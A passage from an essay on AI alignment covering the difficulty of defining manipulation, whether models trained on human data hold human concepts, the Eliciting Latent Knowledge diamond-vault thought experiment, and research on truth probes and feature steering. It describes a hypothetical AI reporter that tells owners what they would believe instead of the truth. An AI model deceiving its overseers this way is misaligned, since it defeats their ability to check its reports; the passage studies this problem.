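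Influence is even harder to define, because people ask a machine questions in order to be influenced by the answers. Forbidding all influence would make the machine useless, so the definition has to permit some and distinguish between informing a guard and manipulating him, which no list of lengths and materials can do.

The word changes its meaning partway through the argument, from a container to a limit on influence. Manipulation is hard to define, which does show that some human concepts are hard to specify, but nobody in the exchange had denied that. The argument also holds only if a machine that understood the instruction would follow it, and a machine could understand an instruction without following it.

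### Systems that already have the word

A system trained on human text and pictures already knows the word "paperclip" and how people use it. An engineer doesn't have to explain wire or half-circles to it, and can ask it whether a clam clip counts. If its training data included modern physics, the discovery of protons won't disturb its concept of carbon. This removes most of the commenter's original difficulty, but having the concept of a paperclip doesn't make the system try to produce paperclips.

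Someone also has to find out what the system represents, and its answers may be unreliable. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault its owners can see only through a camera. A thief might take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. The video would look normal, but the AI's internal model could still register the theft.

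The owners might train part of the AI, called the reporter, to answer "Is the diamond still there?" by giving it many cases in which they know the truth. But two different reporters would pass this training. One reads the answer from the AI's model of the vault, while the other works out what a person would believe after watching the video. They give the same answer whenever the person is right. In the drawer, the engineer could rule out the wrong grouping by labelling one hairpin. Here, only a case in which the owners are deceived would separate the reporters, and the owners would label that case wrongly. Making the AI try to get a "yes" from the reporter would add the problem of search, and this is one of the designs Turner thinks people should give up.

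*Mirage Probes* (2026) describes a finding by Asadi and colleagues that vision-language models confidently, and often correctly, answer questions about pictures they haven't been given. A correct answer about whether there is a paperclip on the desk might therefore come from the wording of the question.

In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues searched inside language models for a representation of truth, without using labels. They relied on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true, so their probabilities should add up to one. Using the representation they found to answer questions was about four percentage points more accurate, on average, than asking the models. But Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that many features other than truth pass the same test. When they added one of two irrelevant words at random to each question, the method often detected which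 word they had added instead of whether the statement was true.

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic had more success with a concrete object. They found a feature in a Claude model that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs. When they raised the feature's activation far above its normal level, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. This is good evidence that they had located the concept and that it affected what the model wrote, but not that the model had taken on a goal such as building a bridge.
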